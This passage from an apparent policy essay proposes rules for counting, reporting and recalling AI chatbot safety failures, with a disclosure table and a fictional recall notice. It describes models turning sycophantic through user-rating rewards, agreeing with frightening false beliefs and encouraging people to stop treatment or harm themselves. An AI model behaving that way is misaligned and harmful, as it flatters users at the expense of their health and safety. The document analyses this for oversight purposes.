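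A harder problem is that a limit on counted failures may discourage companies from looking for them. If the chatbot's owner finds 20% of the 5,000 weekly failures, it reports 1,000. If it improves its scan and finds 80%, it reports 4,000, and its product appears four times as dangerous even though only the scan has changed. The company can correct for this by planting known failures among the conversations, measuring what share the scan finds, and dividing the reported count by that share. Both scans then give the correct total of 5,000. A rule could also set a minimum amount of searching and treat a company that falls short as having crossed the limit.

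Regulators can also reward honesty. Under CPSC's Fast-Track programme, the agency's staff do not make a preliminary finding that a product is a substantial hazard if the company reports the possible defect, stops sales immediately and offers an adequate plan. The agency also keeps most details of companies' reports confidential until it has accepted a plan. This confidentiality conflicts with the public log that the attorneys general want. Publishing the counts promptly and the details later would keep much of the benefit of both.

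Incentives are unlikely to be enough without a legal duty to report. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see nearly all the early warning signs and have the least reason to report them. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, but Sidhu and colleagues found no comparable system in wide use for AI.

Rates can also hide rare disasters. One catastrophic reply a week among 500 million users is 0.0002 per 100,000, which no sensible rate limit would catch. For a few behaviours, the limit should therefore be a single case. International health rules similarly require countries to report any case of smallpox. The attorneys general suggest a similar standard when they write that a single sexual or violent conversation with a child would be troubling.

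But a limit of one failure can lead to overreaction, as the Fable 5 suspension showed. Testers should first try to reproduce the failure. If it recurs in, say, two of 20 attempts, the company can restrict the feature at once and use a severity scale, such as the one Anthropic drafted for jailbreaks, to decide whether to go further. If the failure never recurs, the company has a much weaker case for a shutdown but should keep investigating.

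Finally, a firm rule can give the wrong result in unforeseen circumstances. A news story about suicide might bring many more people in crisis to a chatbot and raise its failure rate even though the model hadn't changed. Withdrawing the chatbot that week could leave them without any help. The safety officer should be able to depart from the rule if the company publishes the reason within a few days. This would create a public record of exceptions, and a company that made one every month would face questions about why.

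The harm done by a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. Let q be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the harm that acting would cause. The company should act when q × H is greater than C. If a rollback would harm users as much as 50 serious failures and would prevent 5,000 if the alarm is real, the company should act when that probability is above 1%. If a shutdown would prevent the same 5,000 failures but do as much harm as 2,500, the probability must be above 50%. Firm, automatic limits are therefore easier to defend for rollbacks than for shutdowns.

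### What companies disclose now

Companies already publish parts of what the attorneys general requested, mostly after famous failures or major releases.

| Request in the letter | Closest published example | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public log of incidents and fixes | OpenAI's post-mortem of the April 2025 update; Anthropic's account of restoring Fable 5 | Each covers one episode and is not a continuing log |
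| Response times | The dates of the rollout, the prompt change and the rollback in the post-mortem | A deadline for the next incident |
| Complaint statistics | OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress | Any count of complaints about sycophancy |
| Changes to training and tests | The new reward signal and the missing sycophancy test in the post-mortem | The weights of the signals, and an experiment that isolates the cause |
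| Direct notice to exposed users | Public posts about the rollback | Messages to people who received harmful replies |
| Test results before rollout | System cards, including sycophancy scores for GPT-5 | A score that would block or reverse a release |

The post-mortem is still the best of these disclosures, and the attorneys general relied on it to explain how user ratings can make a model sycophantic. A company that frankly explains a failure can therefore give regulators material to use against it. Other companies may decide it is safer to publish nothing, which is a good reason to require the same disclosures from every company.

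The lack of failure rates and sycophancy scores is a more basic problem, because without them nobody outside OpenAI could apply the criterion above to the April 2025 update. A monthly table of checked failures, affected users, severity grades and response times would be shorter than the post-mortem and more useful for applying the criterion.

Direct notice is the most difficult request to meet. In April 2025 everyone using ChatGPT's default model was exposed, and a warning to 500 million people would have been irrelevant to most of them. A targeted warning would require the company to search private conversations for signs of illness. It could also backfire, since someone who believes a company is watching her may take the message as proof. The least bad option seems to be a general notice in the app, with separate messages, written with clinicians' help, for the people at greatest risk.

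### A one-page recall notice

The EU already has a standard recall notice for consumer products, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1435* (2024) and applicable from 13 December 2024. The version from Ireland's consumer protection agency, CCPC's *Product Safety Recall* (2024), includes instructions for filling it in. The company must identify the product, state the danger, tell people what to do, and list remedies and contact details. It may not use words that downplay the risk, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or say that no accidents have been reported.

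A standard recall notice normally tells people to stop using the product at once, but a company that hosts a chatbot's model can replace it for them. Users more urgently need instructions about advice they have already received. The failure rate should go near the end of the notice, because "2.4 in 100,000" beside the warning could make the danger sound remote. The company and product in this example are fictional.

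> *SAFETY RECALL: ExampleChat, version 7.2*
>
> 2 March 2027
>
> *Which product is this?* This recall covers ExampleChat 7.2 in our app, on our website and in other companies' products. You may have used it between 22 February and 1 March.
>
> *Why is it dangerous?* This version can agree with false and frightening beliefs. It can also encourage people to stop medical treatment or harm themselves. This can lead to serious illness or death.
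>
> *What should you do?* Do not act on its advice about your health or safety. If you stopped or changed a medicine because of it, call your doctor or pharmacist today. If you are thinking about suicide, call your local emergency number or a crisis line now. In the United States, call or text 988. If your company uses version 7.2 through our API, tell your users about this recall.
>
> *What have we done?* On 1 March we replaced version 7.2 with version 7.1 for all users and business customers. Subscribers can claim a refund for the affected week.
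>
> *What did we find?* In one week, about 12,000 people received seriously harmful replies, or 2.4 in every 100,000 users. Our limit for a rollback is 1.5 in every 100,000. We saw the first credible sign on 27 February. Version 7.1 has the same fault, at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and we are working to repair it.
>
> *When could version 7.2 return?* It will return only after outside testers find that it fails no more often than version 7.1. We will publish their results on this page.
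>
> *Contact:* [free telephone number, email address and web form]. Responsible officer: [name].

A company's lawyers would probably object most to the admission about version 7.1. At the stated rate, the replacement would still give seriously harmful replies to about 5,000 people a week, and users need to know that to decide whether to keep using it.
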